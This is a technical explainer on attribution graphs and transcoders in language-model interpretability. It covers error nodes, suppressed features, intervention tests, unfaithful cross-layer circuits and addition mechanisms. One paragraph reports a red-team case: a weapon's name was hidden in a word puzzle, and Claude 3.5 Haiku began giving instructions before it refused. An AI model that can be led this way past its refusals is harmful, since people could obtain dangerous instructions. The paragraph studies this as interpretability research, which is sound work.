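A small error doesn't guarantee that the features are right, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder than this test, but a graph with small error nodes could still be built from features that divide the computation differently than the model does.

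### Features that other features switched off

Attribution graphs include nodes for errors but not for inactive features, even if a feature's inactivity determined the answer. Most inactive features are irrelevant to the prompt, but some would have been active if other features had not suppressed them.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.0. It receives +3.0 from features that respond to the chat format and −2.5 from features that recognize a famous name. The total is 0.5, so the feature doesn't fire. Without the famous name, the total would be 3.0 and the model would decline to answer. A graph of the actual answer has no node for the "can't answer" feature, so it can't include the −2.5 edge. The features for the famous name may still appear, but the graph doesn't show that they prevented a refusal.

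Explanations of image classifiers have a similar limitation. *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that standard attribution methods highlight only what is present in the input, so they can't directly explain a neuron that responds to the absence of something. The paper uses the term "encoded absence" only when there is evidence of active inhibition, which distinguishes a suppressed concept from one that happens to be missing.

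Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a circuit in Haiku much like the invented one by comparing two prompts. In each, they used a chat format to ask which sport a person plays and requested a one-word answer. Haiku's response was "Basketball" for Michael Jordan, but for Michael Batkin, an invented name, it was an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a person.

The Batkin graph was easier to read because the important features were active. One group of sports features pushed the model to name a sport, but "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features got input from features that fire on almost any chat prompt, which suggests that the model declines by default. They also got input from "unknown name" features, which a generic feature for first names helped to activate. Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's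 sport with "Pickleball".

The researchers then looked for the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt and found that all were inactive or weaker than before. They traced back from these features and found that features for Michael Jordan had activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which gave the "can't answer" features negative input. A reader of an ordinary graph that starts from "Basketball" would have had little reason to look for any of this.

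Interventions mostly supported the explanation. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, and weakening them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' original activations. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

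In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found separate evidence for the general idea. They used autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or film. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The directions also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt. An attribution graph with fixed attention would miss that effect even if it included the inactive features.

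The same circuit helps explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. To explain the mistake, a reader therefore has to know both why the "can't answer" features were inactive and why Haiku named that paper.

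In another case, a prompt hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked how to make the weapon. Haiku solved the puzzle and began to comply before refusing. The graphs of its first few words showed mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path toward refusal. They did not show why refusal failed to start. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the weapon with the request for instructions. When they strongly activated a feature for that combination, Haiku could refuse immediately, but only if they let the attention patterns change.

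### What pruning settings can't restore

Raising the pruning threshold restores nodes that the software removed for having little influence, and these may include more error nodes. Even at the maximum setting, which shows the whole raw graph, error nodes have no inputs and inactive features have no nodes. Both limits still applied to the standard method in 2026. Hanna and Ameisen list errors alongside word embeddings as the sources of their graphs, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) includes only active features.

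Larger dictionaries reduce errors, but with diminishing returns, and the work on autoencoders suggests that some of the error may persist. Engels and colleagues also found that large autoencoders perform poorly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. If transcoders behave similarly, a larger one would help least on the prompts where errors are the biggest problem. Choosing the active features more carefully, without changing the dictionary, reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and barely affected the part that may persist in larger dictionaries.

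Another approach is to give error nodes some inputs. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted 6–10% of the variance in an autoencoder's error from the reconstructed outputs of the components just before it. They suggest this could be useful for circuit analysis right away, though it would leave at least 90% of the variance untraced.

None of this helps with suppressed features. A larger dictionary may contain a suppressed feature that a smaller one lacked, but it also adds to the tens of millions of inactive features a researcher would have to search.

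Contrasting prompts are the most practical remedy so far. The researcher writes two prompts that differ in one important respect, finds the features active on only one of them, and adds those features to the other prompt's graph. This worked for the Jordan and Batkin prompts because someone already suspected that familiarity with the name mattered. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on contrasts gives up some of the method's main advantage, the ability to explore a graph without a hypothesis. A contrast based on the wrong hypothesis would leave the suppressed feature out of both graphs.

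*Circuit-Diff* keeps the prompt the same and changes the model. It uses an existing technique to rewrite one fact in the model's weights, then compares the graphs from before and after the edit. To make the graphs comparable, it measures influence on one answer in each, the old fact in the first and the new fact in the second. The comparison can reveal features that only one version of the model activates, but error nodes may hide the edit itself. If both graphs use the same transcoder, the first edited MLP receives the same input as before, so the transcoder's reconstruction doesn't change and the entire change in that MLP's output goes into the error node.

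Ameisen and colleagues also propose looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from firing. A program would switch off each active feature in turn and record which inactive features became active. Researchers would not have to guess what matters, but the search could be slow. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 features to test.

The search would also miss any feature with two or more suppressors that can each keep it off alone. In the invented example, a second input of −2.5 would bring the total to −2.0. Removing either suppressor would raise it only to 0.5, still below the threshold, so the feature would appear far from firing. This seems likely in practice, since several features suppressed the refusal on the Jordan prompt. Testing every pair would take about 11 million runs.

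Researchers could look for suppression in the fixed connections between features, which don't depend on any prompt, but most of these connections are hard to interpret, and many link features that never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues filter them by multiplying each connection's weight by a measure of how often its two features are active at the same time. If one feature always keeps another from firing, that measure is zero, so the filter removes the connection a researcher would need to see. In August 2025, the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues still listed how to identify important suppressive connections as an open question.

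## How well graphs predict interventions on the original model

An attribution graph describes a substitute model, so its implications for the original model are hypotheses. Researchers test them by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Interventions are a better check on the substitute model than comparing its outputs with the original's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that when only outputs are compared, two mechanisms that always give the same outputs in tests count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the substitute correspond to nothing in the original. In an intervention, the original model produces the response, so a substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. The intervention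 check is only partly independent, though, because the transcoder supplies both the features that researchers change and the later features they measure.

### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

Cross-layer features complicate the experiment because each feature writes to several layers. Adding the change at every layer while the model runs can count it twice. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's activity was partly a response to layer 2's, then a change at layer 2 already alters layer 3, and adding the layer 3 change as well exaggerates the effect.

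Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature, a range of layers, and a factor $M$ by which to multiply the feature's activation. A factor of 0 switches the feature off, which researchers call ablation, and a factor of −1 reverses its contribution.
3. For each layer in the range, calculate what the MLP's output would be if this feature changed and nothing else did.
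4. Run the model again with the MLPs in the range fixed at these calculated outputs and attention fixed at the recorded patterns.
5. Let the MLPs above the range respond normally, and measure the later features and the output.

In the notation used earlier, the calculated output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,d_s^{\ell}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the recorded MLP output, $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes to that layer. Reversing a feature with an activation of 4 therefore subtracts eight times its decoder vector.

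The effect of an intervention depends heavily on the range of layers in which MLP outputs are held fixed. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features promote "DAG" mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layers 13 and above. If the range stops below layer 13, these "say" features can respond to a change in the "Analytics" features and pass it on. If the range includes their layers, the fixed MLP outputs block that response, and the effect on "DAG" should shrink. A weak result may therefore mean only that the range was too long.

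The alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range as the change spreads through it. This includes the indirect effects that constrained patching blocks, but the transcoder calculates them, so inside the range the experiment shows how the substitute responds, not how the original model does. Errors also build up as the software repeatedly encodes and decodes features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph's edges, but Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. The same change to the same feature can therefore produce different results depending on the patching method.

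### Tests over many features

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs with ablations on a sample of 20 prompts. In one experiment, they ablated each feature and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence, which counts paths of every length, best predicted this change, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. The multi-step paths in a graph evidently contain information about the original model that the direct edges lack.

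They also tested pairs of features. They ablated each feature in the graph over three layers, starting with its own, and measured how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. This measure compares rankings, with 1 meaning an identical order and 0 meaning no relationship. The graphs were therefore fairly good at indicating which effects would be large. In the examples they plotted, relatively few pairs had strong influence but no measured effect, or weak influence but a strong effect.

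The correlation doesn't test whether a graph predicts the direction of each change. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of the change. A graph that showed every suppressing edge as an activating one would have received the same score.

The paper's most demanding test compared the local replacement model as a whole with the 18-layer model. The researchers made the same change in both at a single token, with attention fixed, and compared how the two models' internal states changed at each later layer. When they changed features in layer 5, the cosine similarity one layer later was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two changes match, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the two changes have the same length, a similarity of 0.8 implies a squared error of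 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. This matches the measured error, so the replacement model apparently got the size of the effect about right at that point and its direction somewhat wrong.

Agreement became much worse over the following layers. The direction drifted gradually, but the researchers say errors in size could become "catastrophically" large. They suspect this is because the local replacement model fixes the normalization denominators, while in the original these grow with the residual stream and limit its effect. The fixed error terms probably add to the disagreement because they can't respond to a change.

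Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting direction and clearly worse at predicting size, even though they reconstruct the MLPs better and produce graphs with higher scores. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change but, in the largest set, grew slightly faster after that.

A published graph may predict less well than these figures suggest. In this test, the local replacement model could respond to an intervention by activating previously inactive features, which have no nodes in the graph.

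### Why some confirmations are weak

The poor agreement many layers later seems to conflict with the many case studies in which interventions worked. The case studies probably succeeded partly because they tested much less precise claims. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole supernode at once and checked whether other supernodes and the output moved in the expected direction. They call this degree of validation "very coarse".

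Some of the effects were also almost certain to appear. With attention fixed, the direct path from one feature to another is a fixed linear calculation, the same one that produced the graph's edge. In the table of invented numbers near the start, feature A has an activation of 4 and contributes +2.0 to a target whose preactivation is 2.4. Reversing A changes its contribution to −2.0 and the target's preactivation to −1.6, so the target stops firing. The experiment would give this result regardless of how the original model's MLPs worked, because their outputs can't change between A and the target. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and guaranteed if the intervention extends to the target's own layer.

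They reply that indirect effects remain a real test. Suppose a graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. If researchers suppress A, B drops automatically, but the effect will reach C and the word only if the original MLPs respond to the change in B roughly as the transcoder does. This is a fair defense, although the correlation of 0.72 does not separate direct from indirect effects. Some of the pairs behind it must be close enough for the result to be nearly automatic.

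Fixing attention during the experiment removes another source of disagreement with the graph, because both then leave out effects on where the model attends. The two can therefore agree even when the model would respond quite differently if its attention could change.

The choice of layers also favors positive results. For each supernode in the acronym study, the researchers tried different end layers and reported the one that most suppressed the output. Searching is reasonable because a badly chosen range can hide a real effect. But the largest of several results is likely to overstate the typical one, and the graph did not predict the size of the effect.

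Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers often had to push them to negative multiples of their original activations. When they activated an inactive feature, they often made it much stronger than usual. The "say _A" group in the acronym graph contains only one feature and acts through "say DA_". Reversing it had a minor effect on "DAG", and a clear effect appeared only at −5 times its original activation.

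The researchers think the features play the expected roles, but that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. For example, a supernode may omit features that do the same job, and constrained patching makes it hard to measure a feature's whole effect. Both explanations are plausible, but ablation would also have a weak effect if a feature mattered less than the graph suggests. Negative activations never occur in normal use, so a large response to one shows that the model is sensitive to that direction, but not how much it relied on the feature for this prompt.

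Experiments can be more informative when the graph predicts that something will not happen. On the prompt asking for Michael Jordan's sport, the graph has two parallel paths, one through "sport" features and one through features for the name. Suppressing the features on either path greatly reduced the model's preference for "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the features on the other path, as expected if the paths are parallel.

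### Suppressing the digits of 36 + 59

Addition allows more precise predictions because every wrong answer is a number. For "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues built a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which separate paths handle the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a "_6 + _9" feature, which feeds into features for sums ending in 5. Other features respond to a number near 30 and one near 59, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Both paths feed into features for sums ending in 95.

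The researchers reversed each supernode in turn. Reversing the supernode for either last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, including the feature for sums near 92. Reversing the supernodes for the approximate size of either number had the opposite effect. These results support the claim that the two paths are largely separate.

The answers were harder to explain. With the "ends in 6" features reversed, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. A simple explanation is that the size path kept the 9 in the tens place, while the last-digit path had only a 9 left and added it to itself, giving 18 and so a last digit of 8.

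By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should leave two 6s and give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The 98 in the first experiment fit this rule, which would have seemed strongly confirmed if the researchers had stopped there. They warn readers to treat such "numerology" with caution, and the 91 result supports that warning. Both wrong answers stayed in the nineties, as the separate paths imply, but the graph did not explain which last digit would appear.

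In two further interventions, reversing the "_6 + _9" features spread the model's probability over a range of about five numbers, and reversing the features for sums ending in 95 spread it more widely. Both results again fit the broad division of labor, since the size path still limits the answer after the last digit is lost.

### Later tests on language models

Hanna and colleagues reproduced two of Anthropic's earlier findings in Gemma-2-2B. In one, they switched the model's answer on the Dallas prompt from "Austin" to "Sacramento" using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. They chose that range to be late enough for all the changed features to have an effect.

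Their other example begins "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which the model normally continues in Spanish. When the researchers set a group of Spanish features to −2 times their original activations, the model continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The topic stayed the same when the language changed, which supports the separate paths in the graph. However, the paper shows only one continuation, and all 13 Spanish features are in layers 17 to 25 of a 26-layer model. Features that late may promote Spanish words directly, so the result provides little evidence about the longer paths.

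Hanna and Ameisen tested indirect effects more carefully when they studied planning in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word and to write a suitable lead-in. For example, a model that will complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" first has to write "an", not "a". In the graphs, features for "accountant" activate features for saying "a" or "an", which promote the correct article.

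The researchers selected planning features that were active on the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had it in five of their ten strongest example texts. They ablated these features (set them to zero) where the model had chosen the right article, and amplified them fivefold where it had chosen the wrong one. When the right article was "an", ablation made it less likely and amplification made it much more likely. Neither had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because "a" is more common and the model needs no plan to choose it. Amplifying random features did not help, although ablating them sometimes did harm.

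An "accountant" feature could promote "an" directly, without any planning circuit. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all other features frozen so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, and amplification now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must have passed through other features, as the graphs indicate. This is better evidence than most of the case studies offer, because it covers many prompts, includes a random baseline and isolates the indirect effects, which the set-up doesn't guarantee.

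In intervention experiments, the models also seemed to choose a rhyme in advance but rarely prepare the rest of the line for it. The researchers took opening lines of rhyming couplets, suppressed the features for the original rhyme and added those for a different one, using strengths they had found by trial and error. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. If they had planned the whole line around the new rhyme, the words before it should have made that rhyme more likely. To test this, the researchers removed the last word of each line and had the models complete it again while still steering toward the new rhyme. The models were no more likely to produce it after the rewritten line than after the original one.

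### Pair-by-pair tests on image generators

*DifFRACT* contains the most detailed test outside language models. For each of 86 graphs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], the researchers took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They ablated each one in the original model and measured the change in the preactivation of the other 29, which gave 870 pairs per graph. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they ran the rest of the model unmodified, so attention could respond to the change.

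| Model and type of target | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 18-layer language model | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], text features | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image features | 0.62 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 0.58 |

The tests differ too much for small gaps between the rows to be meaningful, but the broad agreement is encouraging, particularly because the image models' attention was free to change. Correlations for individual graphs of FLUX.1[schnell] varied widely around the average, from 0.32 to 0.90. The graphs identified the few strongest effects well, but pairs with similar predicted influence could have measured effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. A graph's strongest connections are therefore more trustworthy than its ranking of the rest.

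Even when the correlation is good, a simpler method might find the same features as the graph. *DifFRACT* tests this with requests for objects in unusual colors, such as a white stop sign, which the model tends to draw in red. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature and three others, which they chose either from the graph or, more simply, by how often they were active at the same time as "red". An annotator who didn't know which method had produced each image found the requested color in 82.1% of images with the graph's features and 76.7% with the simpler method's, a difference that was not statistically significant. But suppressing the graph's features ruined the object in only 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the simpler method. The interventions multiplied features by −80, which is far from normal operation.

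### Ablating the nodes that pruning removes

Researchers have ablated low-influence features, but mostly one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in their first experiment on the 20 prompts, so they must have included many that default pruning would remove. Low-influence features generally had small effects, which supports pruning any one of them. *DifFRACT* tested only the 30 most influential features in each graph, so it provides no evidence about the rest.

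Single ablations can't show whether it is safe to remove hundreds of nodes together. If either of two features is enough to support an answer, ablating one may do nothing while ablating both changes the output. Many tiny contributions can also add up.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, come closest to testing this. They kept only a fixed number of features for each prompt in replacement models of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B built from cross-layer transcoders. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Their faithfulness score measures how much of the full model's preference for the right name remains, on a scale where 0 is the preference on a corrupted prompt and 1 is the full model's preference.

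| Features kept per prompt | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Even with 200 features, about half of the preference was missing. Chen and colleagues also found that ablating a single feature usually had no effect, so a feature that looks unimportant on its own may still matter in combination with others. They added a step that favors features that work well together, and their method then needed only 50 features to reach about the same accuracy as other methods did with 75.

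These scores don't directly measure how much an attribution graph loses when it is pruned. Chen and colleagues ranked features by their own method, not by influence, and compared the reduced replacement model with the full original model. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the transcoders' reconstruction errors. Results for Gemma also varied greatly between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.46 at 200 features.

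None of these studies ran a direct test, which would apply the default pruning to a graph, ablate all the removed features together in the original model, and check whether the answer and the remaining features stay the same.

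## Tests against known mechanisms and rival decompositions

An intervention can show that a graph made a wrong prediction, but in a real language model nobody has the correct graph to compare it with. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a tiny network by hand, so that they know every step of its computation, and then training transcoders on it.

### A two-step circuit reduced to one step

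*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

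$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. When both XORs are true, e, f, g and h add up to 2 and i is 1. Otherwise they add up to at most 1 and i is 0.

The researchers trained a per-layer transcoder (PLT) and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed every output perfectly. The PLT's second-layer features took e, f, g and h as input and fired only when the whole expression was true, as in the real network. When the pressure toward sparsity was strong enough, the CLT's second-layer features never fired, and eight first-layer features produced all the outputs as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each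 detected a false XOR and canceled the values that went with it.

A graph built from this CLT would connect the inputs to the answer in one step, with e, f, g and h as by-products. In the real network, the answer depends on e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. The graph's scores would not reveal this mismatch, because the CLT reconstructs perfectly and so the error nodes contribute nothing.

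The usual intervention might not expose the mistake either, because constrained patching over both layers sets their outputs to values calculated from the CLT. Suppressing one of the lookup features would therefore directly remove its contribution to the answer, as the false graph predicts.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

When Ameisen and colleagues train a CLT, each active feature adds a penalty of

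$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec}}\|\,a\right)$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ joins the vectors that the feature writes to all its layers into one long vector. Suppose that $\lambda$, $c$ and $a$ are all 1 and that each of these vectors has length 1. A feature that writes to one layer costs tanh(1), or 0.76. If it also writes to a second layer, the joint vector has length √2 and the cost rises to 0.89. Using a separate feature for the second layer would add another 0.76. The shortcut costs 0.13 and the real intermediate step costs nearly six times as much. Some CLTs have a fixed limit on active features instead of a penalty, and for those the extra vector is free.

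Doing a deep computation in one step usually takes many more features, which pushes in the other direction. A lookup table for only 16 inputs needs few features, but the researchers accept that one might be infeasible in a language model, where the number of possible inputs is enormous.

They suggest penalizing each layer's vector separately, or letting features write only to nearby layers, but had not tested either change systematically. A developer who tried separate penalties while training CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little difference in how many features were active at each layer.

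### Whether the route matters if the answer is right

One critic of the toy model objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs, and proposed testing both networks on values other than +1 and −1. In the original network, if a is 3, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, then e is 3 and i is 2. The network treats the expression as true even though c and d are equal, because its second layer only adds up its inputs. A lookup table learned from the 16 ordinary inputs would not necessarily make the same mistake.

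The researchers agreed that the test would be useful but did not accept the definition. Two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but a graph of one would be a false description of the other.

Two mechanisms that agree on every input can still respond differently when someone changes an intermediate value. This difference matters when people use attribution graphs to decide what to suppress or edit inside a model, as they often do. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers can ignore it.

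### A transcoder that memorizes what the model doesn't

Single-layer transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a preliminary experiment at Anthropic with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. The network needs two neurons per input, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random data learned almost exactly these neurons.

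Olah then repeated one data point, in which the first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. When it made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that fired on that point and produced the whole answer for it. The ordinary features for the three inputs shifted and no longer fired there. The transcoder had memorized this point, although the original network has no special rule for it.

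Sparsity is again the reason, because the extra feature reduces the number of active features the repeated point needs from three to one. Olah found that such features appear only if the data contain repetition and training rewards sparsity, and that the product of the two determines how strongly the transcoder memorizes.

Web text contains many repeated passages, so language models meet the first condition. But they probably memorize some passages themselves, in which case a memorizing feature is correct. A reader who sees such a feature in a graph can't tell which of the two memorized the passage.

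Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network, each input affects only its own output, but the memorizing feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Penalizing differences between the two Jacobians removed the feature but slightly distorted some of the others. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobians exactly in real models, because neurons there help represent several concepts at once, which adds many small dependencies that a clean description should leave out.

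Olah also sees a reason for optimism, because a transcoder has to reproduce the model's true state after every layer, which limits how far its route can diverge from the model's. Two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same program. This protection is weaker for CLTs. The CLT trained on the XOR network reproduced both layers perfectly but still took a different route, because its first-layer features could produce the second layer's output directly.

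### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

If CLTs in language models take such shortcuts, their early layers should contribute a disproportionately large share of their output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this in two models.

For GPT-2 small, the researchers trained CLTs and PLTs on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. To make the comparison fair, they trained all the PLT's layers jointly, as is necessary for a CLT. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number was similar across the PLT's layers.

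For Gemma-2-2B, they compared attribution graphs built with existing transcoders. They describe 60 prompts, divided equally among memorized passages, prompts they wrote and sentences from the internet, but the caption to their results gives the number as 45. For each graph, they added up the positive edges into the most likely output, layer by layer. With PLTs, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth, whereas with the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

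These results fit the theory but don't establish it. A faithful CLT would also have strong edges from early layers, because its purpose is to represent a lasting feature once, where it first appears. The Gemma transcoders also came from different groups, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. The pattern isn't universal, either. Lindsey and colleagues mention in their joint review that in some of their own training, the number of active features per layer generally rose through the model and dropped only in the last few layers.

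### Two explanations of a memorized license

The MIT License, which accompanies a lot of software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts the last word, "sell", with almost complete certainty. The researchers wanted to know whether the model only recites the passage or also uses general knowledge of grammar.

In the PLT graph, two groups of features combine to produce the word. One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another present-tense verb. This suggests that the model applies ordinary grammar and adds a correction for the memorized text.

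The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell", but the researchers found no equivalent of the group for present-tense verbs. The important features connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which identify particular words or fire on almost everything. A reader would conclude from this graph that the model simply looks up the passage.

The researchers tested whether the verb features were specific to the license by having a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Setting the features to −0.7 times their normal strength changed "sell" to "selling". On a made-up license, the same intervention shifted the prediction toward words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

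The model is therefore sensitive to a general distinction between verb forms, on new text as well as on the license, and the CLT graph omits this distinction. That favors the PLT's explanation. But a model can be sensitive to a direction without relying on it for a particular answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the PLT. The CLT may also have lacked the feature for an unrelated reason, such as its size.

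### Copenhagen and Denmark

The main case for CLTs is that they merge features that a PLT repeats across layers. On the Zagreb and Copenhagen analogy, this helped shorten the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues weight each path by its influence, so a few long but weak paths hardly affect the average.

Besides repetition, the PLT graph for that prompt shows a set of Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature. In later layers, features for the city and the country keep strengthening each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction.

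If the model only carries "Copenhagen" forward, a single node is a convenient shorthand that omits nothing a reader needs. But if the city activates the country, which then reinforces the city, a single node hides a step in the model's reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT would be unfaithful to the extent that this exchange occurs in the original model, but they don't report testing whether it does.

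One way to tell the two cases apart is to compare the direction the earlier layer writes in with the direction of the later feature. If they are nearly the same, the layers are probably repeating themselves. A very different direction suggests a separate intermediate concept. A more direct test is to block what the later layer receives from the earlier one and see whether the later feature remains. In the XOR network, the later feature disappears when this input is blocked.

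### Lookup tables and helices

The longest-running disagreement of this kind concerns addition. In the graph for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use lookup-table features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a transcoder needs these. A feature's preactivation is a constant plus one contribution from each number, so for any four numbers

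$$f(x+y) + f(z+w) = f(x+w) + f(z+y)$$

where $f(x+y)$ is the preactivation on the prompt "x+y". A feature for "the sum is 5" should fire on 1+4 and 2+3. But then the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be too, and the feature also fires on 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can recognize a sum in a single step, so the transcoder needs something in between.

The restriction may not apply to the models themselves. Many of them, including Llama, have neurons that multiply two such expressions together, and a product doesn't have to obey the equation. A transcoder could therefore need an intermediate step that the model doesn't need.

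Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different description by starting with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each model's representation of a number $a$ is close to a helix, which combines a straight line with circles:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^\top$$

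The matrix $C$ places these values in the residual stream, and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning the circles like the hands of a clock. On a dial with ten positions, the hand for 36 points to 6. Adding 59 moves it nine places to 5, the last digit of 95.

To test the helix representation, researchers ran GPT-J on a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced its internal state for that number with a fitted helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21. Using the model's actual state for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using a standard statistical summary with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the summary did better than the helix, so the helix probably doesn't capture the whole representation.

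Lindsey and colleagues cite this case as evidence that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, since they are trained to preserve information and not shape. Olah distinguishes this loss of simplicity from unfaithfulness, because many separate features can approximate a smooth curve accurately even if they make the mechanism harder to understand. Ameisen and colleagues also see the two accounts as complementary, but some of their features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles.

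Later work on Llama-3.1-8B partly reconciles the accounts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that perform addition. They form separate groups, each computing the sum for one period. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked for the same structure in three open transcoders and found that features matching these neurons had almost all the causal effect. Ablating those features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. A feature with a period of ten fires on sums such as 15, 25 and 35, so a reader of a single graph might reasonably label it "ends in 5". Some of the disagreement is therefore probably about labels.

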